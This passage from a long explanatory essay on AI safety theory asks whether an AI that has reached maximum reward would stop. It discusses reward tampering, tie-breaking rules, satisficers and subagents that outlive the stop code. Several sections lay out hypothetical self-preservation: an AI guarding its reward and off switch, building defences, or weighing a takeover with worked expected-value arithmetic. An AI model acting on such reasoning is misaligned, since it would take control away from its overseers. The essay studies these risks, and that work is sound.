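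The agents mostly failed to learn this plan. With the reset action available, 2 of 80 training runs solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. When each reset carried a penalty of 0.01, 3 of 20 runs solved it. With a penalty of 0.1, every run solved it. Metoyer calculated that, in a simplified version of the grid, a perfect planner would stop using the reset once the penalty exceeded about 0.011.

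These agents' behaviour stayed close to random, so they were not guarding a full reward. Metoyer interprets this as a failure of learning, because the reward favoured finishing the task. The experiment supports penalising tampering, but it also shows that designers cannot predict what a trained system will do solely from how much it has to gain.

### Making the reward last

An AI can be certain that its reward is at the maximum now and still care about getting it tomorrow. Suppose a reward maximiser has fixed its reward at 1 per step and can run for up to 1,000,000 steps, but at each step there is some chance that people switch it off for good. If that chance is q and the number of steps is N, its expected total reward is

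(1 − (1 − q)ᴺ) / q

| Chance of being switched off at each step | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 632,000 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | about 952,000 |

The reward at each step is already at its maximum, so the AI can gain only by staying on longer. It could even give up its reward for 1,000 steps to build defences. If these reduced the risk of shutdown from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000, its expected total reward would still be about 570,000, allowing for the chance of a shutdown while it built them.

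*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warns that an agent that finds an easy way to hack its reward "won't be inclined to stop". *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a hypothetical agent that has to learn whether its designers want rocks or diamonds. The agent discovers that it can get more reward by changing its own reward function and avoiding correction. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) considers an agent that maximises its reward until the end of time. Such an agent might seek control over much of human society and the economy to maintain its supply of electricity and spare parts.

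How much an AI gains from protection depends on how far ahead it looks. If it multiplies each successive reward by a further 0.9, as in the earlier example from Everitt and colleagues, its maximum total is 10. A 1 in 10,000 chance of being switched off at each step lowers this only to about 9.99, so the AI has little reason to defend itself. With a factor of 0.999999, the maximum is 1,000,000, and the same risk lowers it to about 9,900.

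The AI must also still be able to plan. *AGI and Wireheading* considers whether extreme reward would interfere with an AI's thinking, as an intense high does with a person's. If it did, someone could turn the AI off. But if the AI could think normally at any level of reward, it could work out how to protect its off switch.

### Could the AI edit its expectations instead?

In a LessWrong debate about hackable rewards, one participant raised a possible exception to this argument. They argued that a superintelligent AI that had hacked its reward would want to protect itself and its reward from its operators, and that the only sure way might be to take over the universe and remove every other agent that did not share its aims. Another participant replied that an AI willing to fake its reward might as well fake its safety too, since it would be much easier to edit its own expectations so that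 it predicted a 100 percent chance of survival.

The first participant answered that an AI would judge this edit by the expectations it had before making it. In the example above, an AI facing a 1 in 10,000 chance of shutdown at each step could edit itself to believe that it had no chance of being shut down, and it would then expect a total of 1,000,000. But before the edit, it believes that the edit would not keep its operators away, so it expects a total of only about 10,000 from making it. It expects hundreds of thousands from building defences, so it prefers the defences.

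The answer is similar to the reason a utility maximiser does not rewrite its utility function. But it also applies to a reward maximiser, which uses its present beliefs to predict how much reward each plan will bring.

The other participant agreed that this was right for an AI that seizes an outside source of reward. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing blue might hold a blue screen in front of its camera and then try to stop anyone from taking the screen away. But the robot might not realise that a certain program was part of itself. If it changed that program to always return a large number, it could accidentally damage how it judged its actions, and then have no reason to worry about anything else.

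This kind of accident could remove the motive for protection, but designers cannot count on it. The robot would have to break its ability to compare outcomes while leaving the rest of its program intact. If it could still predict that losing power would end the large number, it would have the same reason as before to keep the power on.

### The argument of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne

In 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne published a more detailed argument that an advanced AI would protect its reward at our expense. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter had already written in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) that reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to gain power over its own reward.

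The 2022 argument starts with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the AI as its reward. Everything the AI has seen so far fits two explanations of its reward, which could be either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The AI can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the paper, so it will conclude that its reward is the number the camera sees.

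In a short article republished by The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter write that the AI would keep trying to raise the probability that the camera sees a 1 forever. It could always use more energy to guard against asteroids, cosmic rays and human interference, so it would compete with people for "every joule of usable energy on Earth".

In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen sets out the assumptions behind this conclusion:

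1. The AI is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out convinced that the box explanation is far more likely than the camera explanation.
4. Testing the two explanations costs it little.
5. Some course of action open to it would give it enough power to secure its reward.
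6. If it is advanced enough, it can beat less capable opponents whenever winning is possible.

The interviewers asked why an AI clever enough to build a defence against comets would not simply change its own code. Cohen replied that fixing a memory cell at its highest value would not be enough, because people might notice and shut the computer down the next day, so the AI would also have to protect the cell. He suggested that even an AI nearly certain of maximal reward would still act to raise the probability from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷.

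That last step adds only 0.0000009 to the probability, so a penalty of one millionth of the total reward would outweigh it. Cohen's conclusion that the AI would use all available energy therefore depends on there being no penalty for using energy, which is not among the six assumptions. With a small penalty, the AI might still seize a great deal of power, but it would not fight over the last bit of energy. Cohen said it was unclear how to give an agent the human sense that using energy is bad.

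A participant in *AGI and Wireheading* objected that wiping out humanity would be an excessive way to protect an off switch. A drug addict usually hides the addiction instead of killing everyone who might intervene. An AI could kill the first few people who approached the switch and threaten the rest, and humanity would eventually leave it alone. This outcome would be terrible, but less bad than the one Cohen and Hutter predict.

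The table above helps show when an AI would choose the more drastic plan. Suppose a successful takeover would remove all danger and bring the full 1,000,000, while a failed one would bring nothing. An AI that already expected 632,000 would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success was above about 63 percent, while one that expected 10,000 would attempt it at any chance above 1 percent. Operators who threaten to switch off a wireheading AI may therefore make it more willing to attempt a takeover that is likely to fail. But if the AI is capable enough for the sixth assumption to hold, its chance of success is high, and even an AI in little danger would try.

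Cohen describes cases in which the other assumptions fail. An AI that only plays chess is likely to find "I get reward for winning" a much simpler explanation than one involving a computer on planet Earth, so the third assumption fails. An AI that cares only about its next few rewards would lose too much reward by experimenting, so the fourth fails. He is fairly comfortable with an AI that looks only an hour ahead, but warns that it might break the clock that ends the hour. He has also designed a pessimistic AI, which judges each plan by the worst result it considers plausible and so avoids doing anything radically new.

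A more basic criticism is that the AI may have no reason to do the experiment. *AGI and Wireheading* describes an AI that is trained to earn money and rewarded by the amount it earns. It learns to want money long before it understands that its reward is stored at a location in its memory. It could then explain its rewards by its earnings or by that location. Both explanations predict the same rewards, and the first has never been wrong, so nothing prompts the AI to change its goal. It might even avoid the experiment, because it can see that becoming interested in its own memory would make it earn less.

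Cohen treats the source of reward as something the AI still has to discover, whereas the criticism describes an AI that already has a goal that does not depend on what it discovers. Turner makes a similar point in *Reward is not the optimization target*, and Cohen responded to it in the interview. His example was an AI that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another. It cannot know in advance what each game requires, so it must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it can then tamper with what it observes. Cohen also doubted that an AI could become far better than people at getting reward without trying to get it.

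Cohen's reply is convincing for an AI that has to keep learning what to aim for while it works, but less so for one that finishes training with a settled goal and receives no further reward. Such an AI has no stream of reward to protect, though it may still have other reasons to resist shutdown, as Omohundro argued.

### Raising the maximum

Even an AI that was certain of keeping its maximal reward might try to raise the maximum. Whether a higher limit would be an improvement depends on the standard the AI uses to judge it.

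The workshop's utility maximiser would gain nothing by editing its utility function to give a utility of 2 for 2,000 clips, because its present function assigns no extra utility to clips beyond the order. It may even have a slight reason to avoid the edit, because a later version that aimed for 2,000 clips might put the original order at risk.

A reward maximiser whose four-digit counter reads 9,999 might still have something to gain. If it values the number on the display without limit, adding a fifth digit is an improvement, because the reading can then rise to 99,999. If it values the reading as a share of the highest possible reading, both readings are worth 1 and the extra digit adds nothing. The designers may never have chosen between these standards, because both rank every plan the same way as long as the counter has four digits.

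An AI that values the number itself is also hard to stop by attaching a penalty to each step. A memory of n binary digits can hold numbers up to 2ⁿ − 1, so each additional digit roughly doubles the highest possible reward. In the checking example, each recount was worth a tenth as much as the one before, so even a tiny fixed penalty soon ended the process. With added memory, each gain is larger than the last, so if one extra digit is worth a fixed penalty, the next is even more worthwhile. The AI would stop only when it ran out of materials or when expanding further became too dangerous.

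A hedonistic agent, which judges a change by the utility function it will have afterwards, would also prefer a higher limit. Everitt and colleagues rule this out in their model by restricting utility to numbers between 0 and 1. Without such a restriction, the agent would have no best plan, because it could always install a utility function that gives a larger number.

Turchin's "infinite reward" seems to solve this problem. Many programming languages include a special value for infinity, and an AI with that reward would have no larger number to seek. It would also have no reason to protect its reward, since a 1 percent chance of an infinite amount has the same expected value as a 99 percent chance. But the same arithmetic would make every plan with any chance of infinite reward equally good, however reckless, so the AI would have no reason to choose the careful plans over the dangerous ones,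 even before it had received anything.

### A utility that can never fall

A forum commenter suggested a design in 2009 that tries to lock the maximum in:

U(n) = max(U(n − 1), −x²)

Here n counts the ticks of the computer's clock, and x is a number that the AI's keepers or another program supply at each tick. The value of −x² is 0 when x is 0 and negative otherwise, so utility cannot rise above 0. At each tick the AI keeps the higher of its old utility and the new value of −x², so its utility can never fall. If the first five inputs are 3, 2, 5, 0 and 4, then −x² is −9, −4, −25, 0 and −16, and the AI's utility is −9, −4, −4, 0 and 0. The commenter expected an AI that gained control of x to set it to 0 and "retire forever".

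The design removes the AI's motive to guard the input. If utility were just −x², a keeper who changed x from 0 to 4 would lower the AI's utility to −16, so the AI would have a reason to stop people from changing x. With the lock, once x has been 0, its later values don't affect utility.

The AI might still care about being switched off, depending on how it counts utility over time. If it adds up its utility at every tick and the maximum is 0, each tick after it reaches the maximum adds 0, so it loses nothing by being off. If the designers had set the maximum at 1, each of those ticks would add 1, and the AI would want to keep running. But with a maximum of 0, every tick before the AI reaches it adds a negative number, so the AI could improve its total by getting itself switched off.

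The formula −x² also can't exceed 0, since no real number has a negative square. But a program may not follow the formula exactly. Some programs store whole numbers in 32 binary digits, and a result that is too large wraps around to a negative number. If x is 46,341, such a program calculates x² as −2,147,479,015, so −x² becomes more than two billion. A utility maximiser that cared about the mathematical formula would ignore this, while a reward maximiser that cared about the program's output would consider it far better than 0.

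The AI's doubt is harder to remove. A critic pointed out that x has to refer to something in the world, such as the signal from a particular device. The AI might go on building equipment to work out what x meant and whether it was really 0. The commenter replied that x was only a number inside the program and the AI would not care where it came from. This reply removes the question of which device counts, but the AI may still doubt that the number in its memory is what it appears to be.

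The lock has a similar weakness because it depends on the computer remembering U(n − 1). The previous utility can never change in the formula, but in a real machine it is a value in a memory chip, which a power cut, a cosmic ray or an operator could replace with −16. An AI that cares about the stored value therefore has a reason to guard the memory, though it no longer has to guard the input. An AI that cares only about whether x was ever 0 has no such reason, because nobody can change the past, but it can still doubt its record.

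The commenter also suggested a version without the lock, in which the computer skips more and more processing cycles as utility approaches its maximum, until the AI has effectively shut off. The commenter thought this would probably stop an AI of human-level intelligence but not a superintelligent one. To improve the odds, the designers would make it much easier for the AI to seize control of x than to remove the slowdown. This version does not require premise 2, because a computer that has stopped processing cannot act on any remaining motive. The locked version has no slowdown, and the critic noted that an AI would still have to carry out some plan even if its utility really was at the maximum.

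## What an agent does when every action is equally good

Suppose the workshop AI has reached maximum utility. It is certain that it has filled the order, nothing can lower its utility, and that maximum cannot rise. According to premise 3, it will now do nothing.

Let c be the utility of every outcome the AI could still bring about, and let p(o | a) be the probability that action a leads to outcome o. The expected utility of the action is then

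EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × c = c × Σ p(o | a) = c

because the probabilities of all the outcomes add up to 1. This holds for every action, so the set of best actions is the set of all actions. Decision theory permits any of them and recommends none.

An AI is indifferent between its actions if they all give the same utility c, whatever the value of c. An AI stuck at the lowest possible utility would be just as indifferent as one stuck at the maximum. The argument that an AI at maximum utility would stop therefore depends on its choices no longer affecting its utility, not on its being satisfied.

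An AI can also be indifferent among some actions but not others. While the boxes are still in the workshop, the AI rules out setting fire to the building because that would destroy the order. Once the customer has the clips, setting the fire scores 1, like every other action. The more secure the AI's success is, the fewer actions the AI has reason to avoid.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 work on idealised learning agents, calls this situation an argmax tie and says that how the agent breaks it "is irrelevant and can be arbitrary". The choice makes no difference to the agent's expected utility, but it can matter a great deal to people affected by the agent's actions.

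### An arbitrary plan or a random number generator

At the end of the 2009 forum exchange about a utility that can never fall, the critic argued that utility exists to select plans, so if all plans are equally good, the AI will carry out an arbitrary one, which might involve large changes to the world. The commenter who had proposed the design considered this an implementation detail and said that the AI would ideally default to no action. If it picked a random plan instead, it could pick another a moment later, and designers could make it pick a new one at every moment. The commenter argued that it would then be a random number generator, which might be dangerous but much less so than a hostile superintelligence.

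Suppose a harmful plan needs 20 particular steps in a row, and the AI has 10 options at each step. An AI that chooses every step at random has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of completing the plan on a given attempt. Even if it made a million choices per second for a year, its chance of completing the plan would be only about 3 in 10 million. Now suppose the AI has a list of 1,000 complete plans, draws one at random and carries it out. If the harmful plan is on the list, the AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing it. If the AI draws again from the full list whenever it finishes a plan, it has about a 63 percent chance of drawing the harmful one at least once in 1,000 draws.

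The shorter list is more dangerous because a planner has already discarded most of the sequences that accomplish nothing. Sticking to a plan would not explain the difference by itself. An AI that drew one of the 10²⁰ possible 20-step sequences at random and followed it to the end would be no more likely to complete the harmful plan than one that chose each step separately. The critic's worry is therefore reasonable for an AI that searches for coherent plans before comparing their utility.

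An AI that drew a new plan at random at every moment would not finish most plans, but plans may share steps. If 300 of 1,000 equally likely plans begin by obtaining more electricity, the AI has a 30 percent chance of doing this at each draw and about a 97 percent chance of doing it at least once in ten draws.

Choosing actions at random also doesn't prevent harm that takes a single step, and how much harm is possible depends on the equipment the AI controls. Suppose one of the workshop AI's 1,000 possible commands opens a gas valve. If the AI picks a command at random every second, it has about a 6 percent chance of opening the valve within a minute and about a 97 percent chance within an hour.

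### Choosing actions or choosing outcomes

An AI can also break ties by picking an outcome and then working out how to achieve it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. An agent that picks one of these three outcomes at random avoids the ghost two times out of three, while an agent that picks left or right at random avoids it only half the time.

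The difference grows with the number of outcomes. Suppose the workshop AI can bring about 1,000 outcomes. One is being switched off, and the other 999 require it to keep running. If it picks an outcome at random, it has a 99.9 percent chance of having to avoid being switched off, even though it gains nothing by running.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) compare two robots in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that maximised an arbitrary reward function would do everything it could to rearrange the world to increase its reward, probably with catastrophic results. Under the conditions of their model, random behaviour is safe and the danger comes from competence.

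In their model, an agent breaks ties by outcome. Each probability distribution over outcomes that a policy could produce has a number, and an agent choosing between equally good distributions picks the one with the lowest number. With a constant reward, all the distributions are equally good, so the agent would find out which ones it could achieve and bring about the lowest-numbered of those.

The main theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* implies that a constant reward would lead to catastrophe. To perform above a safety threshold, an agent needs a reward function that carries enough information about what its designers want, and a constant reward carries none. But if the agent broke ties by taking the first policy in a fixed list, it would use no knowledge of the world. Marklund and colleagues describe such a policy's performance as useless but benign in the settings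 they have in mind.

The same constant reward can therefore lead to catastrophe or to harmless, ineffective behaviour, depending on whether the agent breaks ties between outcomes or between policies. The theorem makes strong assumptions, including that knowing how much the designers value one outcome doesn't help predict how much they value another. A second version of the theorem lets the agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups.

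### Five tie-breaking rules

The table shows what the workshop AI would do under five rules once it was indifferent.

| Tie-breaking rule | What the AI does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| First option listed | Whatever happens to come first | The order may be accidental |
| Random choice | Switches between idling, pressing clips and anything else it can do | Some single actions are harmful |
| Continue the current plan | Runs the presses until the wire is gone | The current plan may be harmful |
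| Null action | Idles | Designers have to define idling |
| Second objective used only for ties | Pursues the second objective | The second objective may be unsafe |

Many standard programming functions that find the largest value in a list return the first one if several are tied. An AI built on such a function would idle if "stop" came first in its list of actions, and run the presses if "press" came first. The designers might have put the actions in alphabetical order without thinking about ties.

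Random choice is common in theoretical work. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (2025) uses a rule much like the commenter's: when several actions tie for best, the agent picks one of them at random. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also assumes that an optimal agent takes all its best actions with equal probability, but allows for agents that choose among them by a fixed method unknown to the observer.

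An AI that picks actions at random might rewrite its own utility function. Everitt and colleagues describe a realistic agent that refuses only changes that are harmful by its current utility function, and no change is harmful if every possible future has the same utility, c. A random choice could therefore give the AI a new goal, such as making as many clips as possible, and it would then no longer be indifferent between actions.

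Continuing the current plan avoids sudden changes, which may help a machine in the middle of a delicate job. But operators would presumably use a stop code when the AI was already doing something harmful, and under this rule the AI would keep doing it.

A second objective gives designers more control. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (2024) studies a principal who influences an agent by offering bonuses. It first assumes that an indifferent agent will choose whichever policy is best for the principal, then shows how to drop this assumption. If the agent can never return to an earlier situation, the principal can make one policy the agent's only best choice by adding bonuses with an arbitrarily small total.

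A minor objective becomes the AI's entire goal once all its options are equally good by its main objective. Suppose the AI ranks plans by how well they fill the paperclip order, and breaks ties by how little electricity the workshop uses. While filling the order, it would not risk a single clip to save electricity. Afterwards, it might cut the power cable so that nobody could turn on the lights. A tiny bonus for each hour of idleness has a similar problem, because it would give the AI a reason to stop people from disturbing it.

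An AI with a job to do has a reason to disable an ordinary off switch, but no reason to remove a tie-breaking rule that selects the null action, because the rule applies only when all the AI's options are equally good. However, the AI also has no reason to keep the rule, so it might disappear when the AI rewrites its code to run faster.

The null action also has to tie exactly with the alternatives, and rounding can prevent this. On most computers, adding 0.1 ten times gives 0.9999999999999999. A plan with ten equally likely outcomes, each with a utility of 1, could therefore appear slightly worse than a plan certain to give a utility of 1. Designers could tell the AI to treat any difference below one billionth as a tie. Like the penalty of one billionth per count, this would end the repeated counting of clips. The AI would then idle if that was its rule for ties.

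### Defining "do nothing"

"Do nothing" could mean several things to a robot holding a heavy crate above its head. If it sends no commands to its motors, its arms may go slack and drop the crate. If it repeats its last command, which was to raise its arms, it may push the crate into the ceiling. If it holds still, it has to keep adjusting its motors to balance the weight. The safest choice is probably to put the crate down, which takes several deliberate actions.

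The controller of a power plant has a similar problem. If it leaves its settings unchanged, they will be wrong as soon as demand for electricity changes. If it cuts the output to zero, it may cause a blackout. A nuclear reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, so a controller that stopped sending commands could cause an accident.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that a utility company has bought to manage an energy grid's software. If the agent does nothing, the company is no worse off, because people are still running the grid. That would not be true if the company had already dismissed those people and relied on the agent. Likewise, their robot that falls over is harmless only if nobody is underneath it.

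Designers therefore have to define the null action for each machine and situation. The robot, for example, might hold still while people clear the area, then lower the crate and cut the power. This sequence is a small control program, and it can fail like any other. The designers also have to know what the AI will be controlling when it becomes indifferent, which is hard to predict if the AI has escaped and taken over equipment they never planned for.

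### Satisficers

An AI can face a tie between actions before it reaches maximum utility. A satisficer, for example, accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a certain target, so all such options are equally acceptable to it. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong discussed these agents in a series of posts between 2011 and 2015, which LessWrong collects under the tag *Satisficer*.

In one of Armstrong's examples from March 2015, a satisficer needs an expected utility of 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. It might just press the button, but it could also first send out a subagent to turn the universe into cream cheese, or write an enormous Harry Potter story. All these plans meet the target. Armstrong concluded that a satisficer's behaviour is undefined, and that designers who want it to do only the minimum required have to build this in.

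His argument also applies to an AI at maximum utility. The definition of a satisficer doesn't include a preference for less effort, so a satisficer won't necessarily take the easiest route to its target. For the same reason, an AI at maximum utility won't necessarily rest.

Some definitions of a satisficer specify how it chooses. In one, it searches through its options and takes the first that is good enough, so its behaviour depends on the order of the search. Turner and Tadepalli model a satisficer as choosing at random among all the options above its threshold. If most of those options require the agent to survive, it will probably choose to survive.

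Armstrong argued in 2011 that a satisficer able to rewrite itself could easily meet its target by becoming a maximiser, because a maximiser does at least as well by expected utility. A commenter objected that a satisficer already above its target would have no reason to change. Another gave an example in which a satisficer would have a reason. Sally is a satisficer who needs an expected total of 9 paperclips. She gets 8 if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, she can accept 9 or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5. As a maximiser she would refuse them and get 10, which raises her expected total to 9. She can therefore meet her target only by becoming a maximiser before the toss.

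Participants also considered a satisficer that had to keep its expected utility above the target in future. One thought it would blind itself or switch itself off, because without new information its expectations could never fall. This is one of the few goals that might favour stopping. Unlike the goals discussed earlier, it concerns the AI's own expectations, so the AI can achieve it by preventing them from changing. But an AI that had only blinded itself could still move, and might be more dangerous because it couldn't see what it was doing.

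### Habits under a constant reward

The examples so far assume that an AI compares its options explicitly. Many systems trained by reinforcement learning instead have a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible response, and training adjusts these probabilities. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, give a standard formula for this adjustment, which in words is

change to the network ∝ average of (advantage × direction that makes the response more likely)

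The advantage is a response's reward minus the network's expected reward for the same prompt. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every response gets a reward of c, the expected reward is also c, so every advantage is zero and the reward doesn't make any response more or less likely.

The result is the same on average if the formula uses the reward itself instead of the advantage. Suppose a network runs the press 80 percent of the time and idles 20 percent of the time. In a common version of this method, running the press increases the network's preference for pressing by an amount proportional to 0.2c, and idling reduces it by an amount proportional to 0.8c. The average change is

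0.8 × 0.2c − 0.2 × 0.8c = 0

The network therefore has no systematic tendency to press less or idle more. A system trained to make paperclips would probably keep making them after its reward froze at the maximum. However, the individual changes are not zero, so chance could gradually shift its behaviour either way.

GRPO, a popular method for training language models, removes this source of drift by sampling several responses to the same prompt and subtracting their average reward from each response's reward. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that a prompt contributes nothing to the update if all its responses get the same reward.

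*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment close to this case. The researchers selected 190 mathematics problems that a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, had solved in all or none of 512 attempts. When they trained on these problems, the reward no longer drove the updates, which came mainly from a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the model as it was before training.

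Such a penalty could pull a system back towards older habits, but it would lead to rest only if the reference model tended to rest. Some training methods also give a bonus for varied behaviour. If this bonus were the only influence left, it would gradually make the system's choices more random. If training has ended, changing the reward does not alter the network.

A broken reward process might also return random numbers instead of a constant. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) discusses reports that Qwen-Math models improved on a mathematics benchmark after training with random rewards. One explanation is that limiting the size of each update favours responses the model was already likely to give, but the evidence for this conflicts. If this explanation is correct, random rewards could strengthen a system's existing tendencies.

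### A constant reward per step

An agent that receives a constant reward c at each step is indifferent between its actions only if it cannot affect how many steps it receives the reward for. If c is positive, each extra step increases its total reward, which is why the reward maximiser in the earlier example would defend itself against being switched off.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this effect in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, a study of agents that learn to imitate an expert. These agents normally get their rewards from a second network, which scores how closely each action resembles the expert's. In one test, the researchers used an untrained version of this network that gave every action the same positive score. The agent controlled Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose run ends if it falls, so it could collect more reward just by staying upright. It learned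 to earn about 1,000 points per run, about a third of what the expert earned, without seeing any demonstrations.

The incentive to prolong a task can also keep an agent from finishing it. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two positions and a goal. Moving from the first position to the second earns 0.3, moving back earns almost nothing, and moving from the second position to the goal earns 0.477. If each successive reward counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, going straight to the goal is worth about 0.77. Going back once and repeating the first move before reaching the goal is worth about 1.06, so the agent takes the detour. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this survival bias and describes an agent that alternates between rewarded and unrewarded actions to keep a run going.

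If every step earns a negative reward and the end of the run earns nothing, the agent has the opposite incentive, which is to end the run early. Kostrikov and colleagues note that agents trained with such rewards often do this instead of imitating the expert. A reward that is negative while an AI runs and zero afterwards would therefore favour stopping, but the AI might try to get itself switched off too early, as with the 2009 formula.

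### Can the agent still plan?

The example of the robot that accidentally damaged its method of judging actions suggests that a constant reward might disable planning altogether. In another forum discussion, one participant argued that this would happen to any reward maximiser whose reward function returned the largest possible number for every input. With all rewards equal, it would have no way to prefer one action to another.

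This is a good argument that the AI would lose its reasons for planning, but not that it would lose the ability to predict events or carry out a series of actions. If these abilities belong to separate parts of the program, a tie-breaking rule could still select a complicated plan, and the AI could execute it.

Some reward maximisers also store estimates of how much reward each action brings, and these estimates can preserve an old preference after the reward becomes constant. Suppose the workshop AI estimates that running the press is worth 0.9 and idling is worth 0.5. Its reward then becomes 1 for every action. After each action, the AI moves its estimate for that action a tenth of the way towards the reward it received. It runs the press because that has the higher estimate, gets 1 and raises the estimate to 0.91. After ten rounds, the estimate for running the press is about 0.97, while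 the estimate for idling is still 0.5 because the AI has not tried it. The AI would discover that idling was just as good only if its design made it sometimes try other actions.

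## Why subagents may keep running

The commenter who answered Turchin in 2017 doubted premise 4, that if the workshop AI falls idle at maximum utility, everything it started will stop as well. The commenter argued that an AI that had achieved all its goals would presumably no longer direct its sub-programs, but would have no incentive to turn them off.

This argument combines two claims, and each depends on how the designers built the system. The claim that the AI would stop directing its sub-programs assumes that it directed them only to raise its expected utility. If the workshop AI checks on its robot cart only when a check seems worthwhile, it would have no reason to check once nothing is worthwhile. But if the designers wrote a routine that checks the cart every hour regardless of utility, that routine would keep running.

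The claim that the AI would not turn its subagents off matters only if they run until somebody stops them. If the cart needed a new permit from the AI every hour, it would stop within an hour of the AI becoming inactive. An indifferent AI has no reason to stop a subagent or to keep it running. If the AI does nothing, the subagent continues only if it can run without further action from the AI.

An AI that breaks ties by choosing the null action therefore leaves every self-sufficient subagent running. An AI that breaks ties at random might eventually end the cart's program, but it might start several new programs first.

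An ordinary off switch has a similar problem, because cutting the power to the AI's computer does not stop a program that the AI left on another one. The operators of an obedient AI can ask it to close its programs before they cut the power. But a satisfied AI would gain nothing by complying, and it may have the only complete list of what it started. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?* (2026), an opinion piece about companies that retire AI agents, explains that an agent's leftover work can be hard to find because some of it may not be due to start for days and a second agent may be holding part of an unfinished task.

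### An ordering script, a press controller and a delivery agent

Suppose the workshop AI has started three programs to help it fill the order for 1,000 paperclips:

- An ordering script, which has no goal. Every night it reads a stock file and orders 100 kilograms of wire if the file shows less than 50.
- A press controller, which takes its goal from the AI's utility register, the place in memory where the AI keeps its current utility. It runs the presses to raise that number.
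- A delivery agent, which has its own copy of the original goal. It calculates utility as the number of clips delivered divided by 1,000, and it keeps its own count of deliveries.

On Monday evening, with 600 clips delivered, the register reads 0.6. The operators enter the stop code, which sets the register to 1, and the AI goes idle.

The stop code satisfies only the press controller, and even that subagent may keep running. If it is programmed to run the presses while the register is below 1, it stops them. If it instead compares plans by the number they will produce in the register, it becomes indifferent between them, and its tie-breaking rule determines what it does.

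The ordering script does not read the register, so the stop code has no effect on it. The stock file shows 40 kilograms, and the script orders 100 more. Before the stop, the AI updated the file whenever wire arrived, which kept the script from over-ordering. Now nobody updates it, so the file still shows 40 kilograms the next night and the script orders again. After 30 nights it has ordered three tonnes of wire. Help Net Security gives a similar example, in which an agent keeps a customer record current and a separate renewal system reads the record every Monday. If someone deletes the agent, the renewal system will eventually send a customer a quote based on old information.

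The delivery agent still calculates a utility of 0.6 and can gain another 0.4. It finds the presses idle, so it might run them itself or buy 400 clips from another workshop. It might also write 0.6 back into the register, which would restart the press controller and probably the AI, because the AI's utility would have fallen. An AI that foresaw this would still have had something to protect, so a subagent that is still running can undermine premise 2 as well as premise 4.

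Some current systems give their subagents copies of this kind. In *Quine* (2026), which runs each AI agent as a separate process on a computer, a parent gives each child its own written mission and a copy of its history. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, describe what happens when the parent's information changes afterwards. If a parent a starts a child b at time t₀, the child's memory at the start is

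m(b) = m(a) at time t₀

The parent and child then run separately. If a user corrects an instruction after t₀, the parent receives the correction, but the child may continue to act on the old instruction. A stop code that changes only the parent's utility after t₀ would likewise not reach a child that works from its own copy. Cai and colleagues examined three open-source systems for running groups of agents and found that parents and children did not synchronise their memories after the start.

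A different design makes copies less of a problem. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a multi-agent research system, a subagent has no fixed role, and the surrounding program replaces the subagent's instructions and tools with each assignment. Someone who controlled that program could change what the subagent did next without the parent's help, but this might not interrupt its current task.

### What happens without supervision

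The delivery agent's goal may have been safe only because the AI supervised it. Suppose the customer messages the AI on Tuesday to reduce the order to 700 clips. The AI has stopped, so it doesn't pass the message on, and the delivery agent still delivers 1,000. If the AI had started two delivery agents, each with the goal of delivering 1,000 clips and counting only its own deliveries, they would deliver 2,000 in total. If the AI were still running, it would have stopped both when their combined total reached 1,000.

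The delivery agent might not stop after filling the order either. Like the AI, it can doubt its count, so it may keep checking the boxes. It also has reason to resist people who try to turn it off, as Omohundro described, because it cannot finish the order once it is off.

An idle parent would have no reason to supervise its subagents. NDTV's *Claude Code Says "Let Me Find and Kill It"* (2026) describes a small example of the supervision that would be lost. In August 2026, the AI commentator Wes Roth complained that his AI agents kept opening YouTube while they worked on a guide to a video game. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, replied that one of the agents had probably opened a video in the browser instead of using the transcript tool, and set out to find and end it. The story comes from a social media post, so it is weak evidence about how reliably agents supervise each other.

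Other subagents may not be able to take over this role. In the model that Cai and colleagues use, the main agent is allowed to end any other agent, but by default a subagent is allowed to end only the subagents it started itself. This is a sensible precaution while the main agent is working. But if the main agent goes idle, no other agent has permission to end the subagents that the main agent started directly, unless the designers have made an exception.

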